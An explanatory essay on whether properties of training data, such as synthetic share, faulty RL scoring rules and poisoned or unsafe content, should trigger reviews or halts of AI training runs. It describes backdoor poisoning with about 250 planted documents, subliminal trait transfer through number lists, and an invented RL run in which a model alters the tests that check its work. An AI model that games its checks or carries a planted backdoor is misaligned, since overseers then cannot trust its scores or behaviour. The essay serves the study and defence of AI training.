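# Should properties of the training data trigger a safety review or stop an AI training run?

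## What a training-data trigger is and where it acts in a training run

Large AI models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, acquire their abilities through training, a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a body of data. The data influences what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers can measure some properties of the data, such as the share of text that other models wrote or the share of practice tasks with a faulty scoring rule. A training-data trigger (data trigger for short) is a rule that people must examine the data, or that training must wait or stop, when such a measurement crosses a threshold.

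Most existing safety rules for AI development rely on measurements other than training-data properties, mainly the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's results in tests of dangerous abilities. The possible benefit of adding a data trigger depends on how training uses data, which changes from one stage to the next.

### The stages of training

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large number of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement, called an architecture. During training, the model repeatedly processes some data, and each time a program changes the parameters slightly so that the model does better on similar data. A training run is one continuous process of this kind on a chosen body of data or tasks.

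Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Some of this may be synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote or rewrote. Datasets on this scale contain billions or trillions of data points, as Gupta, Walker and colleagues note in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), so nobody can read them through. Developers instead use automatic filters, which range from lists of blocked web addresses and keywords to models that classify each document. Before the run, the developer settles the training mix, the set of sources and the proportion of each. After the run starts, the developer can still change data that the model has not yet reached, but deleting data that it has already processed does not remove that data's influence from the parameters.

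A pre-trained model continues text fluently but may not follow a user's instructions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it on a much smaller, curated set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. People can read a fair sample of these examples, and a mistake found late takes less computation to correct than one in pre-training, because the developer can go back to the pre-trained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 per cent of the computation used for pre-training, and at 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, though these figures date from 2024.

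In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards attempts that scored well. A task, together with its tools, setting and scoring rule, is called an RL environment. The data at this stage include both the environments, which exist before the run and which staff can inspect, repair or drop, and the model's attempts and their scores, which are generated during the run. If a scoring rule is flawed, the model may earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking, and training then reinforces that behaviour.

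Gupta and colleagues use "data" even more broadly, to mean any information a model processes during training or use, including documents that users supply and databases that the model searches. A training-data trigger does not cover the information processed during use.

### The four parts of a data trigger

A complete data trigger consists of a measured property, a threshold, a response and a named person who decides. For example, if more than 5 per cent of a random sample of RL environments have a faulty scoring rule, the run does not start until the head of safety approves it. Without a threshold, reviewers could accept any measurement. If nobody is named to decide, an alarm might reach twenty people without obliging any of them to act.

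OpenAI has proposed something close to a training-data trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any RL run on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a review of training datasets by AI agents and people, and "blocking thresholds" tied to whether models recognise that they are being tested. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that each senior reviewer of the documentation could veto the run. These accounts describe a threshold for the model's behaviour but none for the dataset review. A reviewer could stop the run over concerns about the data, but no specific measurement of the data would require anyone to do so.

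The possible responses differ in how much they disrupt training. In a review, people examine the data, and training may continue in the meantime. A hold makes the run wait for their decision. A halt stops a run in progress, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI used both a halt and a hold in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It did so because of a security incident and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability, not because of an examination of the training data.

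Halting a run leaves the model with whatever it has already learned from the bad data. In a rollback, the developer returns to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the model, and discards all the training since then, both good and bad. Even that may not be enough if the discarded version had already written training text for other models or scored their attempts. Under the OpenAI guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace such uses of a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) and remove their effects.

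### One invented run

Suppose a developer assembles 10 trillion tokens for pre-training. A web crawl supplies 6 trillion, of which 10 per cent are synthetic, and a code collection supplies 2 trillion, of which 20 per cent are synthetic. Another trillion come from human-written books. The last trillion come from a purchased set of textbook-style passages written entirely by another company's model.

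A trigger can first act when the developer decides whether to admit a data source. The developer's rule requires a review of any source that is more than half synthetic, so a data specialist finds out which model wrote the textbook set, reads a sample and approves it. If the specialist had rejected it, the developer would have lost the purchase price but no computation.

A second rule applies to the whole mix just before the run starts. It requires a hold if more than 25 per cent of the mix is synthetic. The four sources together contain 10 trillion tokens, of which 2 trillion, or 20 per cent, are synthetic, so the plan passes. The training team then decides to run the textbook passages through the model twice. The mix now has 3 trillion synthetic tokens in 11 trillion, about 27 per cent, so the run must wait until the head of research either approves the change or drops the repeat. A check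 on sources alone would have missed this change, because the synthetic share rose through repetition and not through any new files.

Pre-training and fine-tuning go ahead, and the developer moves to RL with 40,000 environments. Staff have checked a random sample of 500 and found faulty scoring rules in 10, or 2 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent limit. Three weeks into the run, a monitoring program checks 1,000 of the highest-scoring attempts and finds 80 in which the model altered the test meant to check its work. That is 8 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit for a halt, so the run stops. Staff search the saved checkpoints and find that the model began altering tests between the eleventh and the twelfth. They roll back to the eleventh, repair the environments and resume training.

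The 2 per cent and 8 per cent figures are compatible. The first counts environments in which a human reader noticed faults. The second counts successful attempts, after three weeks of training that favoured whatever scored well, including exploits of holes in the environments. During RL, measuring the newest data also partly measures the model's behaviour, because the model produced that data.

### How compute and capability triggers differ

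A compute trigger is based on the total number of operations used in training. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 53,000 of these processors a week at that speed. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and an outside party, such as the company that rents out the processors, can verify it without learning proprietary details. Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and advise against using it to determine which precautions a developer must take.

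Capability triggers rely on tests of the model itself, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A strong enough result requires new safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has all four parts of a trigger, with tested ability as the measured property. When a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

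These tests come closer to measuring harm than a count of operations does, but they need a model to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, warns that they measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. They may also understate the model's abilities if testers allow it fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

| Trigger | What it measures | Earliest reading | What it misses |
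|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | An estimate before the run | What the data contains |
| Capability | Results in tests of dangerous abilities | Once there is a partly trained model | Abilities that the tests fail to draw out |
| Data | Contents and proportions of the training mix, or faults in tasks | Before admission; for RL attempts, only during the run | What the model will make of the data |

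Developers already combine the first two. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early version of OpenAI's framework called for capability tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. A more recent proposal falls between the two. OpenAI's leaders want common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

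The main practical advantage of compute triggers is that they can be measured early, and data triggers share it, at least for pre-training and fine-tuning. But data triggers are much harder for outsiders to verify. A company that rents out processors can count operations, but to check what share of the data is synthetic, someone has to look at the data or trust the developer's records, and developers have commercial and security reasons to keep both private.

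### The basic argument on each side

The case for data triggers starts with timing. A capability test can find a dangerous ability only once a model has it, but a data check can happen before the ability exists and before the developer has paid for the computation. Gupta and colleagues make this argument about personal records and child sexual abuse material, reasoning that a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a specific item that was never in its data.

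Gupta and colleagues also think that policymakers have focused on the wrong measures. In a comparison of laws, bills and policy papers, they found numerical limits on operations and on parameters. Several of the documents also mentioned "large" amounts of data, but none said how much was large. Yet a smaller model can outperform a larger one. On a standard test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and one with 3 billion scored 73.4. Those two models differ in design as well as in training data, so the gap can't be attributed to data alone. Their other example is stronger evidence. A small Llama 2 model, after fine-tuning to use retrieved documents, answered questions better than the generally much stronger GPT-3.5. A rule that stops a run would go further than the measures Gupta and colleagues propose, which are better filtering, standard documentation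 of datasets and joint evaluation of model and data.

The objection is that a data trigger measures a cause whose effect is uncertain. Much of the support for this objection comes from the same paper. Gupta and colleagues describe "derivation", in which a model combines pieces of harmless information into something sensitive that none of them contained, and they say that nobody yet knows how far current models can take this. A filter that inspects documents one at a time would pass every piece. They also acknowledge that researchers are still working out how many examples a model needs to become proficient at a given task, which makes it difficult to set a threshold. A trigger may hold up a run that would have turned out well, or a reading under the limit may reassure people about a model that goes on to learn something dangerous from unremarkable material. In the invented run, the 27 per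 cent figure described the mix accurately, but the head of research could not have told from it alone whether the mix would make the finished model any worse.

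## The share of synthetic data: what it measures and what it predicts

The 27 per cent figure in the invented run depended on how the developer counted. Counting the repeated textbook passages only once would have given 20 per cent. Leaving the model-written web pages, which usually carry no label, out of the synthetic count would have given about 22 per cent (2.4 trillion of 11 trillion tokens). Only the 27 per cent figure crosses the 25 per cent threshold, although the data are the same in all three cases.

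### What counts as synthetic

The term "synthetic data" covers very different materials. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues had a model rewrite some web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English, turn others into questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from outlines. A rewritten page keeps much of its human author's content, while the model supplies most of the content of a new chapter.

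A stricter definition of synthetic data could exclude rewritten pages, and a looser one could include human-written text that a model only selected. Under the looser definition, if a developer runs a classifier over its whole web crawl, every page it keeps would count as synthetic.

The share of synthetic data also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or documents. A mix of a trillion tokens of human-written books and a trillion tokens of synthetic textbook chapters is half synthetic when measured in tokens. But if each book has 100,000 tokens and each chapter has about 450, the average length of Kang and colleagues' chapters, the mix contains 10 million books and about 2.2 billion chapters, so more than 99 per cent of its documents are synthetic.

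In reinforcement learning the model writes every attempt, so if attempts count as synthetic data, the share will be close to 100 per cent in every run. A count of the environments and graders that a model wrote would be more informative at that stage.

For pre-training and fine-tuning, a workable definition of the share of synthetic data is the number of tokens that a model wrote or rewrote divided by the number of all tokens used in training, with each token counted every time it is used. It helps to report newly generated text, rewritten text and text of unknown origin separately. Web data will always include some text of unknown origin, because programs that detect model-written text make mistakes.

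Without an agreed definition of synthetic data, it is hard to say how much of current models' training data is synthetic. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, write that a large portion of leading models' training data is already synthetic, but they give no percentage. Kang and colleagues (2025) write that synthetic data is less prominent in pre-training the largest models than in pre-training small ones. Both claims could be true, since developers use synthetic data heavily after pre-training. Meta, for example, trained its 2025 Llama 4 models on synthetic reasoning data in a separate "mid-training" stage. A regulator could not compare two companies' percentages without knowing which training stages and kinds of text each had counted.

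### Model collapse

The best-known reason to worry about a high synthetic share is model collapse, a loss of quality over successive generations of models that train on their predecessors' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish an early and a late form in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). In early collapse, the model loses the rare words, facts and situations in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

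The main cause is sampling. Suppose that one page in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and that a model which has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 pages to train the next model. On average one page will mention the disease, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none will. If none does, and the next model trains only on those pages, the disease is lost permanently because later models have no examples to learn from. Real models also introduce errors, since they cannot represent the data exactly and training does not find the best possible parameters.

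Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the text, used it to write a continuation of every 64-token block, fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. Fine-tuning on the original text improved perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). When later generations used only generated text, they reported a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which, given the baseline of 34, probably means perplexity rose by that much. When each generation also received a random tenth of the original text, the loss was minor.

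Training on a mix that was roughly 90 per cent synthetic did little damage in the study that made model collapse famous. The comparison is imperfect because the generations of models that kept some original text trained for ten passes through the data, while the others trained for five. The test was also harsh because the researchers generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which makes rare material less likely to survive than random sampling would.

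### Replacing data and adding to it

In most early work on model collapse, each model generation's output replaced the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new output to it, which is closer to how text builds up on the web.

They worked out the answer for linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The true weights are w\*, and generation n learns the weights wₙ. Each generation labels T examples for the next one, and each label includes random noise with variance σ². The noise in generation n's new labels causes an error eₙ in its weights. These errors are independent of one another and average zero.

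If new data replace old data, generation n learns only from its predecessor's labels, so it starts from the predecessor's weights and adds an error:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, and therefore wₙ = w\* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The variances of independent errors add up, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times the error after one. With d weights to learn, this gives

error = n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

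*Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already established this steady growth.

If data accumulate, generation n learns from n blocks of equal size, all with the same inputs. Its weights are the average of what the blocks would give separately. The n − 1 older blocks together give wₙ₋₁, and the new block gives wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, so the new error enters with a weight of only 1/n:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², and the total becomes

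error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many generations follow.

With 10 weights, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first generation's error is 0.1. Under replacement, the error rises to 1.0 by the tenth generation and 10 by the hundredth. Under accumulation, it is 0.155 by the tenth generation and 0.163 by the hundredth.

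The synthetic share predicts these errors badly. Under accumulation, nine of the ten blocks are synthetic by the tenth generation, but the error is only 55 per cent above that of a model trained entirely on original data. Under replacement, the share is 100 per cent at both the second and the hundredth generation, although the error grows fiftyfold between them. A developer would learn more by checking whether the original data are still in the mix and how many generations of models separate them from the newest text.

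Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. The models predicted text worse with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but as well or better when synthetic stories were added to it. Quantity alone does not explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew as fast as the accumulated one still got worse, only more slowly. With image models, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reports that, in a simple statistical model of language, training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse, while the outcome of training on both real and synthetic data depends on how much synthetic data the developer adds.

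GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the story experiment, so the data were 100 per cent synthetic by authorship from the start. Human authorship therefore cannot explain why these stories protected later generations, which they did because they stayed fixed.

### The claim about 1 per cent

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that synthetic data can cause collapse even when it makes up as little as 1 per cent of the training data. They use "collapse" to mean that adding more data eventually stops reducing the error. A model can collapse in this sense without performing badly or worse than its predecessor, so their result need not contradict the points above.

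Their analysis also starts from linear regression. In its simplest case, with many more examples than weights,

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows, so the total cannot fall below the second.

With 100 weights, a noise variance of 1, a large mismatch of c² = 1 and a synthetic share of 1 per cent, the floor is 0.0001. At 10,000 examples the first term is 0.01, a hundred times the floor, so the effect of the synthetic data would be too small to notice. The two terms become equal at a million examples. The 1 per cent figure therefore matters to a developer that hopes to gain by enlarging an already huge dataset, but it is not a level at which models break down.

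The formula also shows why the share alone is a poor basis for a threshold. A mix with 30 per cent well-matched synthetic data (c² = 0.01) has a floor of 0.0009. A mix with 5 per cent badly matched synthetic data (c² = 1) has a floor of 0.0025, nearly three times as high. A 25 per cent threshold would stop only the mix with the lower floor.

Dohmatob and colleagues use "synthetic" for any data that follow a different pattern from the test data, which would include unrepresentative human writing. In their language experiment, they trained a small GPT-2 model on mixtures of two sets of stories, both written by models. Mixtral wrote the "real" set, and another GPT-2 model wrote the synthetic one. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, and the researchers expected an eventual plateau.

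This theory and the one about accumulation make different assumptions about the generating model. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, the generator is trained on the same growing body of data, so its output gets closer to the truth as T increases. Dohmatob and colleagues assume the mismatch stays fixed. Which assumption suits a real run depends on what produced the synthetic data and how well, and a developer can't learn either from the percentage of data that is synthetic.

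### What mixing experiments found

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest direct test of how the share of synthetic data affects training. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web and synthetic text in different mixtures. With the larger amounts of training data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same predictive performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster than those trained only on web text.

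Textbook-style text did worse. A mix with 67 per cent of it fell behind plain web text, and a mix with 33 per cent overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens. For small models and small datasets, the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5 per cent.

For rewritten text, the best share was about 30 per cent. This is a rough figure, because the finer search tested 20 per cent and 50 per cent but nothing in between. Still, a 25 per cent threshold like the one in the invented run would delay training on a mix close to the best these experiments found.

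| Study | Synthetic share | Kind of synthetic data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | About 90% in each generation | Continuations of Wikipedia text | Minor loss |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 80% by the fifth generation | Stories, with all earlier data kept | No loss |
| Kang and colleagues | 33% | Rewritten web pages | 5 to 10 times faster learning |
| Kang and colleagues | 67% | New textbook chapters | Worse than web text alone |
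| Dohmatob and colleagues (theory) | 1% | Badly matched examples | Error eventually stops falling |

Larger generating models did not always produce more useful training text. Text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from one with 70 billion was no better still, and in one comparison it was worse.

All of these studies measure how well a model predicts text or fits data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess safety and studied only a single round of training, with models far smaller than the leading ones. A model that predicts text well may still be dangerous, perhaps more so, because better prediction generally comes with greater ability. Collapse could affect safety indirectly, for instance if a model lost information about rare medical emergencies or languages with few speakers, but an average score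 on ordinary text could easily fail to reflect that loss.

Thakur and Hausenloy address safety more directly. They worry that attackers could mass-produce misleading training data, that models could stop reflecting the values people express in real conversation, and that small biases could build up as models retrain on their own output. They support these concerns with arguments but no experiments, and they propose no threshold. Their remedies all add synthetic data: simulated attacks that teach a model to resist real ones, extra examples of under-represented cases, and text that illustrates chosen values. If a trigger were based on the total share of synthetic data, every safety example a developer added on this advice would bring it closer to a hold.

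### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The traits that model-written data can transmit are a better reason to watch it than its quantity. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" model trained on data the teacher generates, even when the data has no visible connection to the trait. They named this effect subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program threw out every answer that was not a properly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal.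 A control student trained on lists from a teacher that had no such instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, students of animal-loving teachers named several of the animals more often than the control did.

The researchers then tried the same with politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers. The student whose teacher was instructed to love Trump named him in about 78 per cent.

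Both students were fine-tuned on the same amount of entirely synthetic data in the same format, so no threshold on the synthetic share could have separated them. Reading the data would hardly have helped either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one trait teacher's lists from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The effect was nearly absent in Mistral's Ministral model. For some animals, such as dogs and elephants, the Qwen student moved away from its teacher's preference.

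#### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output, even number lists, shifts its parameters slightly towards the teacher's, and the student acquires the trait as a result. Training on the same output changes a model with a different starting point in different ways. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work that traced much of the signal to rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving the tokens at those positions out of training removes most of the effect.

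Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much subliminal learning depends on shared lineage, the history that two models have in common. They used families of small open models whose starting parameters and training data are on record. For each pair of models, they counted the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and measured the gain in those runs.

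| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is far stronger between copies of the same model, but it can also occur between models that share neither starting parameters nor data order. The largest gain between two such Pythia models was 61 points.

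Two other papers also found little or no transfer between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama student learned a slight preference for cats from a Qwen teacher's numbers, naming them in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. However, according to Tang and colleagues, two other teams have passed preferences between model families through filtered natural-language text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

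Abilities, like preferences, can pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated everyday instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting by 16.8 percentage points in a student with the same base model, but by essentially nothing in a student with a different one. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to reproduce what was never in its data. This holds for a specific record or image, but the first student acquired part of a skill from examples that did not use it.

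#### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. They found that transfer peaked at intermediate sizes of the add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in its training and in 13 per cent with no prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

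Tang and colleagues obtained transfer when they fine-tuned all the parameters, which refutes the claim that the effect always needs LoRA. But their model had only 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues' models had 4 and 7 billion. Most of these experiments fine-tuned a student only on one teacher's output, so they don't show how much of a trait would survive in a pre-training mix of trillions of tokens from many sources. The finding justifies asking which model wrote a dataset, but not automatically halting a run whenever teacher and student are related.

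### Provenance as an alternative measure

A developer can use the synthetic share to check whether the final mix matches the plan, whether synthetic data are displacing the original data, and whether the run is outside the range that earlier experiments covered. These checks don't test for dangerous abilities or bad intentions, so an unexpected share is better grounds for a review than for a halt.

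To assess the risk of hidden traits, the developer needs a record of where the data came from (its provenance). For model-written text, this record covers the generating model, its base model and earlier lineage, the instructions it received, and the checks that people or programs made on its output. A provenance trigger could require a review of any dataset, however small, that was written by a model with the same base as the one being trained. It could also put the run on hold if the generating model had failed a safety test or nobody could identify it.

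A provenance rule would flag different data than a limit on the overall share of synthetic data. Suppose the developer in the invented run fine-tunes on 10,000 answers from its own previous model, which shares a base with the new one. At 500 tokens each, the answers total 5 million tokens, or 0.00005 per cent of the original 10-trillion-token mix. A limit on the overall share would not catch so small an addition. A provenance rule would send the answers to a reviewer, which would be justified if the previous model had shown signs of deceiving its users.

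A provenance record has to include the models that scored or corrected the training text, which in RL means the graders, as well as the models that wrote it. In a method called on-policy distillation, the student writes all the training text itself, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would give to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences still pass from teacher to student, and that a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 did. The record should also go back several generations, since reasoning flaws can pass from earlier models too.

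Testing the teacher's behaviour also doesn't reliably show how much bias it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on invented documents, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. Teachers that had seen it at the start were about as biased as those that had seen it at the end, but passed on much less of the bias to their students. A reviewer who measured only the teachers' behaviour would have rated them as equally risky.

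A strict rule on lineage would be hard to apply in practice. It might cover most of a large developer's synthetic data, because the developer's own models are the obvious source, and reviewers who have to approve everything soon stop reading closely. Outsiders would also struggle to check the records. Thakur and Hausenloy point out that plans to govern AI through the flow of data rely on observing data as it passes between organisations, and that the same people may generate synthetic data, process it and train on it.

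Testing the data's effect directly would narrow the problem. Before admitting a dataset, a developer could fine-tune one copy of its base model on a sample and a second copy, as a control, on equivalent data from a trusted teacher, then compare the two in behavioural tests. This check adapts the design of the subliminal-learning experiments and takes little compute compared with a full training run. The developer could then set a threshold for how much the two copies' behaviour may differ.

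A clean result would not be conclusive. Testers could miss a preference as strong as the one for wolves if they don't know which traits to look for or don't use the same system prompts as in training. The result also depends on which checkpoint they test, because Tang and colleagues found that some checkpoints of a model pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly, while others do the reverse. A trial on an early checkpoint could therefore come out clean even though the same data would change the finished model.

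## Harmful, poisoned and hazardous content: when a percentage misleads

Developers cannot tell what a model will learn from a dataset by knowing who wrote it, because people also write insecure code, wrong medical advice and technical papers on dangerous viruses, and an attacker can plant text on the web to corrupt models that later train on it. The simplest trigger is a limit on the share of such material, such as a hold if more than 1 per cent of the documents are harmful. This works only if the harm depends on the share. For some hazards the share hardly matters, and for others most of the harm occurs well below any limit a developer would be likely to pick.

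### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to give the model a hidden or harmful behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the cue. Ordinary tests rarely include the cue, so the model passes them.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a very large model, that would mean an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data to make it write gibberish after a cue phrase.

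The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the cue raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 points. A rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. A limit of 0.001 per cent would have stopped the smallest model's training run but allowed the largest model's, although both ended up with the same backdoor.

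The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in the team's other experiments. They gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a cue. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean data.

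If 250 documents were also enough to poison the invented run, they would make up about one in 24 million of its 10 trillion tokens, and a random sample small enough for people to read would almost certainly miss them. This assumes that the finding holds for a dataset nearly 40 times the size of the largest one the team tested. But an attacker could probably plant far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of a typical pre-training dataset.

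Neither 100 nor 250 poisoned examples is a safe limit. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, while a backdoor that makes a model carry out a harmful series of actions may or may not need more examples. The backdoors may also fade, since further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. The team did not test whether any of their pre-training backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives.

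One document confirmed as deliberately planted should therefore be enough to trigger a hold, whatever its share of the training data. Whoever planted it could have planted others, and staff need time to search everything from the same source.

### Unsafe images

The percentage matters much more for ordinary unsafe content, at least in image generators. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections of captioned images that differed in size and in the proportion of unsafe images. An image counted as unsafe if an automatic classifier flagged it for violence, nudity, weapons, self-harm or a similar category. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe material, and the classifier judged the results.

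| Training images | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe images | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |

Two of these models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but their results differ by 5.6 percentage points. Of the two models with a 1.2 per cent share, one trained on eight times as many unsafe images as the other, but their output did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

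All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training on only a million images repeated each one about eight times as often. To separate the effect of the unsafe share from that of repetition, the researchers trained another model on data with a 0.6 per cent unsafe share and then doubled its training time. The unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent, whereas doubling the share instead added 1.6 percentage points.

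Poisoning probably differs because clean text almost never contains the attacker's cue, so nothing in it teaches the model a different response to that cue. With unsafe images, millions of safe ones also affect how the model draws people, streets and weapons in general, so the balance between the two matters.

Even here, a percentage limit is hard to set, because the curve is steepest near zero. A 1.2 per cent share of unsafe images produced about two-fifths of the total increase between 0 and 9.6 per cent. A 5 per cent share produced about nine-tenths of it, so a limit of 5 per cent might look cautious but would permit most of the damage. The effect also varied by category. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images in the 1.2 per cent collection but contributed only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise, while nudity made up 27.9 per cent and contributed 1.8 points.

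Finding no unsafe images in the training data gave little assurance that a model's outputs would be safe. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a model only on images that four different classifiers all accepted, 13.6 per cent of its outputs were still unsafe. The main experiments used model-generated images. A model trained on real photographs that had passed the original filter produced 23.1 per cent unsafe outputs, more than a model trained on the unfiltered model-generated collection. The researchers suspect that a model can combine individually safe parts into unsafe pictures, a visual counterpart of the "derivation" that Gupta and colleagues describe.

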